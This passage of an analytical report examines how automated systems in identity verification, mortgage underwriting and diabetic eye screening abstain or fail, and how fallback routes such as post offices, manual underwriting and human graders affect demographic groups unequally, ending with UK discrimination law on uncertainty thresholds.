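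The margin is wider when some groups are small, and the darkest skin-tone group had only 576 participants. Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all had rejection rates for this group close to the top of the allowed range. Including Dingo, four of the five systems had high rates for the same group, a pattern that testing each system separately can't detect. This is weaker evidence than four independent results, because the same volunteers used the same phones with every system, but it is still a reason not to treat Badger's clean result as proof of equal performance.

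The study left out people who gave up partway through. Fatima and colleagues think this may have made the rejection rates too low, because those people may have been less comfortable with the technology. The rates may also be too high in another respect, because participants never learned whether they had passed and so had no reason to retake a poor photograph. Users of a live service might retake one.

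The published results also don't cover the records check. GSA had bought 11 products for the study, including some that check personal information, but the paper reports only on the five that use a document and a selfie. A group whose members often move house or change their names could fail the records check more often even if the face matching were perfect.

### The report that GSA promised

The 2024 paper does not show which step caused each rejection, so readers cannot tell how many rejections were wrong answers and how many were abstentions. GSA had said in *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* that researchers would identify the step with the most false rejections, look for demographic trends at each step, and test whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. In *Equity study on remote identity proofing*, GSA promised a report in the 2025 fiscal year on the causes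 of "false negative or inconclusive results".

That fiscal year ended in September 2025, and in November the page still listed the report as forthcoming. GSA does not appear to have published it or announced that it was canceled.

Tests by the Department of Homeland Security provide a little of the missing evidence. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that accuracy in these tests depended on the type of document, the issuing state and the phone used. If poorer people have older phones, they could fail more often even if the face-matching software has no racial bias.

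The study is also hard to apply to live services. *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) reports that a GSA privacy document lists six companies the agency used for the study. The public can't match those companies to the animal names, so someone rejected by a real service can't tell whether it uses Marmot or Dingo.

### From Login.gov to the post office

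Login.gov users who cannot upload their identity document, or who prefer not to do the check online, can go to a post office. A clerk compares the person's face with the photograph on the document, and the name and address with those entered online. According to *USPS IPP-B Spot Checks*, a page in Login.gov's staff handbook, more than 18,000 post offices offered this check in September 2025, and 99% of the public lived within ten miles of one.

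A post office visit solves the problem of a blurred photograph or a failed face match. It helps much less when a person's records are wrong, because Login.gov checks those records before it issues the barcode that the person takes to the clerk. *Login.gov identity verification with biometric flow* (2024) shows that people who fail the telephone check five times can either wait six hours to try again or choose the post office. But Login.gov also asks for a Social Security number and a telephone number on the in-person route, so they may have the same problem there.

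Login.gov's help page *Common Identity Verification Failures* says that records can take from a day to several months to reflect a new name, address or telephone number. Login.gov cannot override a failed check in the meantime. It refers people who can't pass to the agency whose service they wanted, and urges agencies to keep another way of verifying them. A newly married woman who has changed her surname could therefore fail online, fail to get a barcode, and have to rely on whatever alternative the agency offers.

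GSA tested the post office route in early 2024 by letting people choose it at the start, without first failing to upload a document. Of those who proved their identity in person, 57% had chosen that route at the start. The trial ran until 1,000 people had reached the in-person stage, so it can't show how many others dropped out before reaching a post office.

GSA has figures on drop-out but doesn't publish them. Login.gov's director, Hanna Kim, said in Nextgov/FCW's *GSA's identity service on track to meet key standards, program director says* (2024) that people define a pass rate in several ways and that a published figure could be taken out of context. GSA shares the rates with individual agencies. One of them, the Small Business Administration, told GAO that 30–40% of its users' attempts to create an account failed. That figure covers account setup, including its confusing security options,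 not the identity check.

Cruz Cain (2026), in *Identity Verification*, told Congress in July that Login.gov had offered all users a remote identity check with a selfie since March 2025. She also said that GSA had still not agreed with agencies on when it would fix the technical problems those agencies had reported, including high failure rates.

### Video calls with ID.me

ID.me, a private company, checked the identities of unemployment claimants for about half the US states during the pandemic. Congressional investigators found that its automated check could not verify 10–15% of benefit applicants (Insurance Journal, 2022). The company sent these applicants to video calls with its staff. In 14 states, the average wait for a call was more than four hours.

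The wait after a failed selfie varied enormously between states. Technical.ly reports that in April 2021 it averaged nearly ten hours in North Dakota, about six hours in Washington state and about six minutes in New Jersey, where another company also offered checks in person. Many applicants had just lost their income when they faced these waits. There seem to be no public figures for how many people received their benefits late or gave up because of the waits, or for how the failures and waits differed by race, age or disability.

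ID.me also controls access to the most sensitive online services of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Since 2022, taxpayers have been able to choose a video call instead of a selfie. That year, the head of the IRS told senators that ID.me verified about 70% of users, compared with about 40% under the old system, which relied on questions about personal history. Abandoning face matching could therefore leave more people without access, depending on what replaced it.

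GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025) found that the IRS could not show that it had set measurable goals for the service. ID.me gives the IRS a "true pass rate", but this leaves out people who abandon the process and people whom the company considers very likely to be fraudsters. Leaving them out can hide differences between groups, as an invented example shows:

| Per 100 genuine users | Group A | Group B |
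|---|---|---|
| Pass | 80 | 64 |
| Fail | 10 | 8 |
| Give up | 10 | 28 |
| "True pass rate" | 89% | 89% |
| Share who get access | 80% | 64% |

The rate also excludes genuine taxpayers whom ID.me mistakes for fraudsters, although that is probably the most serious error the system can make.

People who cannot see the screen may be especially likely to give up. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), blind and low-vision people describe trying to verify their identity for US government services. One participant said the whole process fails when they have to photograph a document, which both Login.gov and ID.me require. One workaround was to ask a sighted stranger for help through a live assistance app, which could mean showing that stranger an identity document. The study relies on interviews and online posts, so it can't give a failure rate, and the GSA study did not report results by disability.

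### A wrong "no" and a missing answer

A false mismatch and an unreadable photograph both halt a benefit claim. What happens next depends on the fallback, as it did in the benefit scheme in the first section.

Suppose the automated check fails 10% of genuine people in group A and 20% in group B. If the fallback verifies 95% of those who fail, 0.5% of group A and 1% of group B remain shut out. If it verifies only half, perhaps because the queue is too long or it relies on the same faulty records, 5% and 10% are shut out. These figures are the same whether the software gave wrong answers or no answer.

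The distinction does matter when a service uses it to decide what to offer next. A Login.gov user whose document won't upload can go to a post office. If the system instead detects signs of fraud, the user gets an error code and a phone number, and has to call and answer questions that determine whether the fraud team will investigate. Until that team settles the case, the user sees a screen telling them to call each time they try to sign in. The IRS similarly suspends access for people ID.me flags as likely fraudsters until someone reviews the case. A genuine user may therefore be better off with a photograph the software can't read than with one it wrongly treats as a fake.

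## Mortgage applications without an automated approval

Most US mortgage lenders run applications through software that either recommends approval or leaves the decision to a person, who may underwrite the loan manually. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, studied nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019. The software withheld approval from 14% of Black applicants and 5% of White applicants. Lenders then refused about 60% of the applications without an automated approval and 7% of those with one. Differences in credit scores and debts explain most of the racial gap in refusals, but credit scores may be less reliable for some groups than for others, and manual underwriting has stricter rules.

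### What the software recommends

Three systems processed most of the applications in the study: Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter handled 63%, Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor 14%, and a scorecard from the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) 11%. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The FHA insures loans, mainly for people with small deposits or lower credit scores.

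Each system estimates the risk that the borrower will fall seriously behind on payments. It considers credit history, savings, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments. It cannot use race, or use neighbourhood as a substitute for race.

The result combines "approve" or "refer" for the risk with "eligible" or "ineligible" for the loan programme's other rules. In an example from Bhutta and colleagues' 2021 draft, an applicant's risk is acceptable but their debt payments exceed 50% of income. The result is "approve/ineligible", and the applicant may need to borrow less or pay off another debt.

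The lender makes the final decision. Like the residence check in the EU Settlement Scheme, the software cannot refuse anyone. After a referral, Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2019) tells lenders to look for mistakes in the application and the credit report, and for circumstances that might excuse past credit problems. If the corrected file gets the same result, the lender may underwrite the loan manually but doesn't have to.

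### What manual underwriting adds

Under Fannie Mae's *Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025), a lender that underwrites manually must assess how the applicant's risks combine, confirm that the credit data are accurate, and document its reasoning and evidence. The lender also takes on more legal risk, because Fannie Mae waives some of the lender's guarantees about a loan when Fannie Mae's software approves it, but not after a referral.

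Manual loans also have tighter financial limits. Fannie Mae allows a debt-to-income ratio of up to 50% for loans that go through its software, but only 36% for manual loans, or 45% if the borrower has a high enough credit score and savings. Under Fannie Mae's *Eligibility Matrix* (2026), someone buying a single-family home with a deposit below 25% and a debt ratio between 36% and 45% needs a credit score of 720, or 700 with six months of mortgage payments in savings.

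These limits could exclude more Black applicants than White ones. In Bhutta and colleagues' data, the average Black applicant had a credit score of 685, a debt ratio of 43% and a loan worth 91% of the home's value. The averages for White applicants were 726, 38% and 83%. A buyer with the average Black figures would fail the current manual test regardless of her savings, while a buyer with the average White figures would pass with no savings requirement. This is an illustration, because the averages are several years old and include FHA loans, and the software would probably have approved both buyers.

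According to the FHA's *Manual Underwriting of the Borrower* (2016), lenders must underwrite a loan manually if the scorecard refers it, if they downgrade it, or if the loan programme requires it. In 2013 HUD, the government department that includes the FHA, set the usual limits for manual loans at 31% of income for housing and 43% for all debts, with exceptions for borrowers who have other financial strengths.

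Lenders can add their own requirements, known as overlays. In *FHA Overlays* (2026), one lender accepts credit scores as low as 580 with an automated approval but requires 620 without one. An applicant with a score of 600 and no automated approval would have to find another lender. Fannie Mae buys loans on manufactured homes, and loans above its standard size limit, only if lenders underwrite them with its software rather than manually.

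Manual underwriting presumably takes longer, but there seem to be no good public figures on the delay. Bhutta and colleagues analysed a national survey of people who had recently taken out mortgages. Black borrowers were 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to report redoing paperwork because of processing delays, and 4.5 points more likely to report a postponed closing date. These figures don't separate manual from automated underwriting, so they don't show that referrals caused the difference. The survey also leaves out everyone who failed to get a loan.

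### Who went without an automated approval

US lenders must report their mortgage applications to regulators. Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential version of these records, which includes credit scores and the software's recommendations. They kept applications for 30-year fixed-rate loans to buy or refinance the borrower's own home, and left out those that applicants withdrew or never completed. In the table, "no automated approval" means that the software's result was not both "approve" and "eligible".

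| Applicants | No automated approval | Refused by the lender | Lender and software disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Black | 14% | 18% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 7% | 11% | 10% |
| Asian | 5% | 10% | 8% |

If coverage is defined as the share of applicants the software approved, it was 95% for White applicants and 86% for Black applicants. If lenders had approved everyone the software approved and refused everyone else, the gap in refusals would still have been about 9 points, close to the actual gap.

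Lenders refused only 7% of the applications that had an automated approval, but so many applications had one that these refusals made up about 63% of the total. Lenders also accepted about 40% of the applications without an automated approval, or some 227,000 over the two years, so the person making the decision mattered a great deal for applicants in this group.

### The unexplained gap of 1 to 2 points

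Bhutta and colleagues then used regression to compare applicants who had similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans, and who had the same lender and the same result from the software. Lenders still refused Black applicants 2.0 percentage points more often than White applicants. The gap with White applicants was 1.4 points for Asian applicants and 0.9 points for Hispanic applicants.

Lenders may have treated these people differently because of race, or they may have known something about them that the researchers did not. The software's decisions are some evidence for the second explanation. The software had no information about race, yet it approved Black applicants 1.5 percentage points less often than White applicants with the same recorded characteristics. It must have used facts missing from the researchers' data, such as savings, which lenders could also see.

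The team also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was by how often it refused White applicants with given characteristics. The unexplained gap between Black and White applicants was 3.8 points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 points among the least strict third. Stricter lenders' loans also had fewer missed payments, even among borrowers with similar credit scores and debts. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the gap of 1 to 2 points overstates the role of unequal treatment.

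This conclusion is more convincing for Black applicants than for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The software approved Hispanic and Asian applicants about as often as White applicants with the same recorded characteristics, so there is less sign of hidden risk among them. Lenders often attributed the extra refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Those reasons may be honest, but applicants are also more likely to submit an incomplete application when their loan officer gives them little help.

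### Why another study finds a gap of 7.8 points

*The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) examines more than 30 million home-purchase applications from 2018 to 2024. In 2024, Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be refused than White applicants with similar incomes, loan amounts and loan types at the same lender. According to the text, this comparison also controls for debt-to-income ratios, but the regression table does not mark them as included.

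The larger gap arises mainly because the public records omit information, above all credit scores. Bhutta and colleagues measure the effect of these omissions by adding information in stages.

| Information taken into account | Black–White gap in refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 points |
| Income, loan amount and type, co-applicant, county and month | 8.4 points |
| Also credit score | 5.0 points |
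| Also debt-to-income ratio and loan relative to home value | 3.2 points |
| Also the lender | 2.7 points |
| Also the software's result, for applications that had one | 2.0 points |

Credit scores account for the largest drop, although the size of each drop depends on the order in which information is added. Without credit scores, Bhutta and colleagues' gap of 8.4 points is close to García and Garriga's 7.8. García and Garriga calculate that, to explain the whole gap, missing factors would need only about a third of the influence of the included ones, and they consider this plausible.

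The 2-point estimate is therefore a rough upper limit on how differently lenders treat Black and White applicants with the same finances. The 7.8-point estimate also includes the effect of lower credit scores, which make it harder to buy a home even if every lender applies its rules equally.

The Minneapolis Fed's *Lenders more likely to deny conventional mortgages to people of color* took credit scores into account and found that Asian, Black and Latino applicants in the Minneapolis–St Paul area were two to three times as likely to be refused as similar White applicants. The White refusal rate was only 1.7%, so the gap was about 2 to 3 points, close to the 2 points above.

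Among applications that the software referred in 2024, García and Garriga report refusal rates of 9.1% for White applicants and 17.3% for Black applicants, far below Bhutta and colleagues' 60%. García and Garriga do not explain why their rates are so low. Part of the reason may be that Bhutta and colleagues also counted ineligible loans as lacking an automated approval. The two studies also cover different years and loan purposes. Until someone reconciles the figures, it is uncertain how well the 60% describes what happens after a referral today.

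### Evidence that automation narrows gaps

Hurtado and Sakong's *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* found differences in access to loans between minority borrowers and otherwise identical White borrowers, even with the same loan officer at the same bank. Differences in loan cost were close to zero. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost.

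Volkova (2021), in *Loan Denial Rates Elevated for Minorities*, likewise reports that minority applicants are refused more often and that the gap is wider when lenders underwrite manually. Neither finding proves that automation narrows the gap, because lenders send many of the hardest cases to manual underwriting. The gap there could be wider even if underwriters were as impartial as the software.

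The narrowing of the gap in refusals over time also fits the idea that automation helps. A study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s, when manual underwriting was far more common, found that they refused Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than White applicants with similar finances. Bhutta and colleagues later found comparable gaps of 1 to 2 points. But they attribute the narrowing mostly to better compliance with fair-lending law, and lending changed in many other ways over those decades.

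Online "fintech" lenders automate more of the application process than other lenders, but their unexplained gap between Black and White applicants was 1.9 points wider. This suggests that more automation does not necessarily make lending fairer. Software that ignores race may prevent some biased decisions, but a lender can still apply overlays or lose applicants who struggle with the paperwork.

### When credit scores contain more noise

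*How Costly Is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, although the research so far treats the scores as an equally good measure of risk for everyone. This lower precision is a direct reason why a model might be less certain about some groups, even if it is not biased against them on average.

An invented example shows how noise could affect approvals. Two equally creditworthy groups each contain 80 applicants with a 2% risk of default and 20 with a 22% risk. The software approves anyone whose estimated risk is 5% or less.

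Everyone in group A has a long credit history, so the software can identify the 80 low-risk people and approve them. In group B, half of the low-risk people and half of the rest have histories too short for the software to tell them apart. It assigns all 50 the average risk of 6% and refers them. In total, it approves only 40 people in group B and refers 60, of whom 40 are low-risk.

The estimates are calibrated in both groups, since 6% of the people with short histories will default on average, so better calibration would not help. The software needs information that separates low-risk people from high-risk ones, such as whether they pay their rent on time. Fannie Mae's software did not use rent payments in 2018 and 2019, but it does now.

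Noise can also increase approvals. If the limit in the example were 7%, the software would approve all 50 people with short histories, and group B would have 90 approvals while group A would have 80. Ten of the people approved in B would have a 22% risk of default, so some of them might have been better off without the loan.

Manual underwriting could help the low-risk people whom the software refers, for instance if an underwriter looked at their rent receipts. But Fannie Mae's standard manual rules also set minimum credit scores, so manual underwriting relies partly on the same noisy scores as the software and applies stricter limits.

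### A referral can mean high risk, not uncertainty

In the example, the software refers 20 people in group A because it has good evidence that they are high-risk. In group B, it refers 10 people for the same reason and 50 because it has too little evidence. All 80 get the same result. More data would change the decision for many of the 50, but not for the other 30.

Fannie Mae describes "Refer with Caution" as a sign of greater risk of serious delinquency, not of missing information. A mistake in a credit report can also cause a referral. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* lets lenders underwrite such a loan manually if there isn't time to correct the report.

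The figures of 14% and 5% therefore don't show that the software is less certain about Black applicants. Lenders report its recommendation but not the risk it estimated, and Fannie Mae does not publish the algorithm. Repayment records would help somewhat, but they exist only for people who got a loan.

### Applicants without a credit score

People without a credit score are the clearest case of missing information. When none of the borrowers on an application has a score, Fannie Mae's software can assess their cash flow instead. Lenders may be stricter than the software. Forward Lending's *Fannie Mae Product Matrix* (2025) requires every borrower to have at least one valid score to qualify for an automated approval, so a couple could fail because one of them has never had a loan or credit card, even if the other has an excellent credit record.

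These people are also missing from the main results. Bhutta and colleagues dropped about 827,000 applications that lacked a credit score, debt-to-income ratio or loan-to-value ratio, and another 785,000 that had not gone through one of the three main systems. Lenders were very likely to refuse applications with no automated recommendation, and minority applicants were more likely to lack one. Including these applications widens the overall Black–White gap in refusals from about 9 percentage points to nearly 12.

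## Diabetic eye screening and photographs the software cannot grade

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness but often has no early symptoms, so screening programmes regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. Software can now grade the photographs within minutes. If a photograph is too poor to grade, the software explicitly abstains by returning "ungradable".

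Poor photographs are most common among older people. The burden of an ungradable result depends on whether a person then looks at the same photograph or the patient has to travel to a specialist. Automated screening has coincided with a large rise in eye tests among Black patients at one US health system, but this rise may not extend to people whose photographs the software can't grade.

### What makes a photograph ungradable

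The camera photographs the retina through the pupil and the lens. A small pupil lets in too little light, and a cataract clouds the lens. Both become more common with age.

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* examined 141 factors that might prevent a result. The software could not analyse images from about 60% of patients whose cataract obscured the view. Staff failed to get any image for roughly 40% of patients with the smallest pupils, under about 3 mm. The failure rate was also 40% for one make of camera. Half of the patients with swelling at the centre of the left retina, a complication that threatens sight, had no image. Each of these groups had fewer than 50 patients, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest failures can be common among people who already have eye disease.

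Eye drops that widen the pupil make the photographs easier to grade, and the English programme uses them. In Liberia, a camera designed to work without drops produced ungradable images 26.7% of the time, according to *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*. The researchers then excluded 232 of the 1,589 participants because eye conditions prevented good photographs. Among the rest, about 17% of images were ungradable. Like ID.me's "true pass rate", the 17% figure leaves out many of the people least likely to get an answer.

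Cheaper cameras can have lower contrast and capture a smaller area of the retina. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues adapted grading software to a handheld camera with both limitations. They found no racial, ethnic or sex bias among 626 participants, although a trial of that size could miss a modest difference.

Some groups also have more ungradable images for reasons other than age. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, people with ungradable images were older, lived in more deprived areas, and were more often male and non-White (*UK Biobank retinal imaging grading*).

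### Eight systems in North East London

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial systems on images from 202,886 screening appointments. They compared the results with the final human grades, which were complete for 201,438 appointments. About 39% of these were with South Asian patients, 32% with White patients and 17% with Black patients.

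The human graders could not grade 2.8% of appointments. Their *Supplementary appendix* (2025) gives the counts behind these rates:

| Group | Ungradable to human graders |
|---|---|
| Aged 30 to 44 | 0.6% |
| Aged 45 to 59 | 1.2% |
| Aged 60 to 74 | 3.1% |
| Aged 75 and over | 6.8% |
| White | 3.2% |
| Black | 3.4% |
| South Asian | 2.3% |
| Women | 3.1% |
| Men | 2.5% |
| Most deprived fifth of areas | 2.7% |
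| Least deprived fifth of areas | 3.2% |

Age makes by far the largest difference to the rate of ungradable photographs. It may also explain the low rate for South Asian patients, who were on average almost seven years younger than White patients. It can't explain the rate for Black patients, which was slightly higher than for White patients even though Black patients were on average three years younger. The patterns for sex and deprivation are the reverse of those in UK Biobank, so neither seems to have a consistent effect.

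These rates describe human abstention, and neither the paper nor its appendix gives a separate rate for software abstention, overall or by group. Rudnicka and colleagues asked the companies to distinguish poor photographs from technical failures, such as a corrupted file, but counted both as positive results, together with signs of disease. This makes sense for their proposed use, in which the software clears low-risk patients and sends everyone else to a human grader. But a high positive rate could then come from false alarms, abstentions or both. One system, DRISTi, gave positive results for 66% of people aged 75 and over who had no disease that needed a referral, compared with 25% of those aged 30 to 44. The published figures do not show how much of that gap was abstention.

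All eight systems flagged 96.7–99.8% of moderate-to-severe retinopathy cases and 95.8–99.5% of cases at the most advanced stage. Differences between groups were typically below 2 percentage points but reached 7 points at older ages. Rudnicka and colleagues found no systematic bias by ethnicity, sex or deprivation at these stages.

Detection was less even across ethnic groups for all disease that needs a referral, most of which is milder. DRISTi flagged 91.0% of such cases in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients. Also, only eight of the 25 companies that the team invited chose to take part, and one reason for withdrawing was doubt about how well the software would perform on the London images.

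### When the software answers and people cannot

An ungradable photograph is a problem for triage if the software reports no disease, because no person then looks at it. The next table shows how often each system gave a positive result, which would send the case to a human grader.

| System | No disease needing referral | Disease needing referral | Ungradable to human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 44% | 87% | 65% |
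| EyeArt | 40% | 98% | 96% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 60% | 96% | 77% |
| MONA | 14% | 84% | 36% |
| NEC | 70% | 99% | 84% |
| OphtAI | 26% | 90% | 56% |
| Remidio | 19% | 87% | 51% |
| Retmarker | 25% | 84% | 56% |

MONA would save the most human work, but it reported no disease in 64% of the appointments that people could not grade. The software may have read some of those photographs correctly, but it may have graded others when it should have abstained.

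This affects older people most. If the ungradable cases count as needing attention, MONA flagged 87% of the cases needing attention among people under 30 and 59% among those aged 75 and over. Without the ungradable cases, the figures were 90% and 76%, so including them doubles the age gap from 14 points to 28.

The difference between ethnic groups depends on the system. MONA flagged 43% of ungradable cases in Black patients and 31% in White patients, while Retmarker flagged 49% and 63%, respectively. A low abstention rate for a group could therefore mean that its photographs are good, or that the software grades bad ones it should decline.

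A simple safeguard is to also send photographs to a human grader when the person did badly on a sight test. This rule raised the share of ungradable cases that DRISTi would send to a grader from 65% to 90%, and the share of all appointments that needed human grading from 50% to 56%.

### A second look at the same photographs

England's programme already employs human graders, so patients would not need another appointment if the software declined to grade their photographs. A grader would open the same images and could also see the patient's age and eyesight results. If the grader couldn't read the images either, a senior colleague would decide whether to refer the patient to a hospital eye service.

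Human grading is a good fallback, but it is weaker for the group that needs it most. Over eight years at two London programmes, first-stage graders recognised that a referral was needed in 99.4% of patients under 30 with active, advanced disease, but in only 91.7% of those aged 75 and over. Cataracts and small pupils make photographs harder for both people and software to read. As a result, more of older patients' photographs are ungradable, and graders are less accurate on the rest.

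### A journey to a specialist in Thailand

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used software from Google. Google also ran the study. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses normally photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to review them. The software could give a result in less than ten minutes.

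The software also rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the technology site Fudzilla. Clinics often had poor lighting, and its quality standard was too strict for those conditions. Staff had to tell patients with rejected images to see a specialist elsewhere. Frustrated nurses spent time retaking photographs or trying to edit them so the software would accept them.

A strict quality standard protects accuracy on the images the software grades, but here it meant that patients with ungradable images had to travel to a referral appointment instead of waiting for a specialist to read their photographs. Patients who couldn't take a day off work or afford the travel could end up worse off than before, even if a specialist could have read their photographs. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes a change to the study's rules, under which eye specialists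 review ungradable images instead of the clinic automatically referring the patient. This brings the Thai fallback much closer to the English one.

An invented example shows how much it could matter to have a specialist review the photographs before patients are referred. Suppose the software can't grade photographs of 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, and half of the patients referred to a specialist attend. With automatic referral, 10% of older patients and 2.5% of younger ones never get a result. If a specialist first reviews the same photographs, can read three quarters of them, and refers only the remaining patients, those shares fall to 2.5% and about 0.6%. The gap between the age groups shrinks from 7.5 percentage points to about 2.

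### Referral from US primary care

In US primary care, the software can work without a human grader. A clinic takes the photographs during an ordinary appointment, and the patient learns the result immediately. Johns Hopkins Medicine, in Maryland, refers patients to an eye specialist if the result is either positive or "non-diagnostic". An abstention therefore requires a second appointment, but patients also needed one under the old system, in which doctors referred them for an eye examination without photographing their eyes first.

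Many patients never went to that examination. A Johns Hopkins team led by the eye surgeon T. Y. Alvin Liu reported in 2024 that the share of patients with a yearly eye test rose from 46.1% in 2019 to 54.5% in 2021 at clinics that introduced the software, and stayed at about 40% at clinics without it. Among Black patients, the share rose by 12.2 percentage points at the clinics with the software and fell by 0.6 points at the others. The gap between Asian and Black patients at the clinics with the software shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5. Among patients who did not speak English, the share rose by only 2.8 points.

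This is encouraging, but the clinics were not chosen at random, and the pandemic disrupted care during the same period. The team also counted an examination by the software as an eye test. If that included examinations with a non-diagnostic result, some patients in the higher figure still did not know whether they had diabetic eye disease.

Liu's team then studied what happened after a referral. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) reports that African American patients made up 64.9% of the 393 people whom the software referred and 44.4% of the 3,352 whom clinicians referred. These percentages show only who was in each group. They don't establish the higher chance of referral that the press release describes, because clinics with the software may have had more African American patients.

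An analysis that adjusted for social and medical differences provides the better evidence. It found that the software programme was associated with more African American patients seeing an eye specialist (p = 0.02), according to the abstract on the University of Wisconsin's website. The trade magazine The Ophthalmologist notes that the study was exploratory, used existing records and covered only one health system. The abstract describes the 3,745 patients as referred to the eye institute, but the press release says they visited it, so the number who attended is unclear.

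Michael Abràmoff, a co-author of both studies, holds patents related to the software and is an investor in, director of and consultant to its maker, Digital Diagnostics. He also led the handheld camera trial.

### Positive results and ungradable ones

Liu suggests that patients are more likely to attend when they get an immediate result and clear instructions than when they are asked to come because something might be wrong. That explanation fits patients with a positive result, but a patient with an ungradable photograph gets no diagnosis and is still asked to come only because something might be wrong. The reported figures for the 393 software referrals combine the two groups, so they can't show whether patients with ungradable photographs attended less often.

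Randomised trials have the same limitation. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, tested the software on young people with diabetes. The review *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that everyone offered the software completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given a conventional referral. Of the participants with an abnormal result, 64% went on to see an eye-care provider, against 22% of the control group. These last two figures are not directly comparable, because the control group had no abnormal result to prompt a visit. Young people also have few ungradable photographs, and Abràmoff is again a co-author.

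In a Rwandan trial, 275 patients met the software's criteria for referral. Of those who got their results immediately, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader (*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*).

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* combined six studies and found that attendance was 1.89 times as high with software as with usual care, though results varied widely. The largest gains came where clinics switched from referring everyone to referring only selected patients. Four of the studies also included other measures to encourage attendance, so the software may account for only part of the increase.

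Missing the appointment can be serious even for someone who has not had a positive result. In Scotland, 3,567 people had ungradable images at their first screening and no recorded result from the usual fallback, an examination with a microscope called a slit lamp. At their next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had it, and 28% still had ungradable images (*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*).

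A US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives checked the records of 799 patients who had a full eye examination within a year of an ungradable result. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reports that 2.6% had the most advanced stage of retinopathy and 2.9% had swelling at the centre of the retina. Sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among these patients than among others, so for those who are examined, an ungradable result is no reason for alarm. The figures exclude patients who did not attend an examination, and a clinic that doesn't track them can't know how many have sight-threatening disease.

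## Abstention under British discrimination and data protection law

A lender that hides uncertain predictions from its loan officers could be breaking British discrimination law, even if it applies the same uncertainty threshold to everyone. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Unequal Uncertainty*. They believe the paper, first posted in 2025, is the first detailed analysis of such thresholds under UK law. They also argue that showing officers the prediction with a warning is legally safer. No court has ruled on either practice, and there is little evidence that warnings lead to better decisions.

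### Hiding a prediction or flagging it

In both designs, a person makes every decision and the model's prediction is only advice. Selective abstention hides the prediction when the model is too uncertain, so the person decides without it. Selective friction always shows the prediction but adds a yellow flag when the model is uncertain.

Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives an applicant a probability p of repaying a loan, the entropy is

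H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 50%, and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. A threshold of 0.72 selects probabilities between about 20% and 80%, the same range as in the earlier example of Chow's rule. For a yes-or-no question, an entropy threshold is therefore equivalent to a confidence threshold.

Their main example is a model that predicts whether a loan applicant is a low or a high risk. They assume that its probabilities are calibrated for the population as a whole but not within each group. Groups with sparse or noisy credit records, a problem that also affects mortgages, are likely to have more uncertain predictions. Under selective abstention, officers decide more of these groups' applications without the model. Under selective friction, an uncertain prediction can lead to four results:

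| Uncertain prediction | Officer's decision | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Refuse | Sound judgement, or following a biased prediction despite the flag |
| Low risk | Refuse | Facts the model lacks, prejudice, or excessive distrust of a flagged prediction |
| Low risk | Approve | Sound judgement, or uncritical acceptance |
| High risk | Approve | Knowledge of the applicant that the model lacks |

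The second row worries Sargeant and colleagues most, because the applicant would have got the loan if the officer had simply followed the model.

### Direct discrimination

Under the Equality Act 2010, a lender discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex, race or disability, even if its intentions are good. A lender can justify treating people differently because of age if doing so is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but the Act gives no such general defence for the other characteristics.

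An uncertainty threshold is not defined by any protected characteristic. A neutral criterion can still discriminate directly if it corresponds exactly to one, as pregnancy does to being female. Uncertainty is a much looser proxy because it depends on data quality, conflicts between an applicant's features and how well the model fits, so members of every group fall on both sides of the threshold.

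In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth proposed a broader test of whether the outcome would have been different but for the protected characteristic. Sargeant and colleagues accept the argument in principle but think the link between uncertainty and group membership is too indirect to meet the test.

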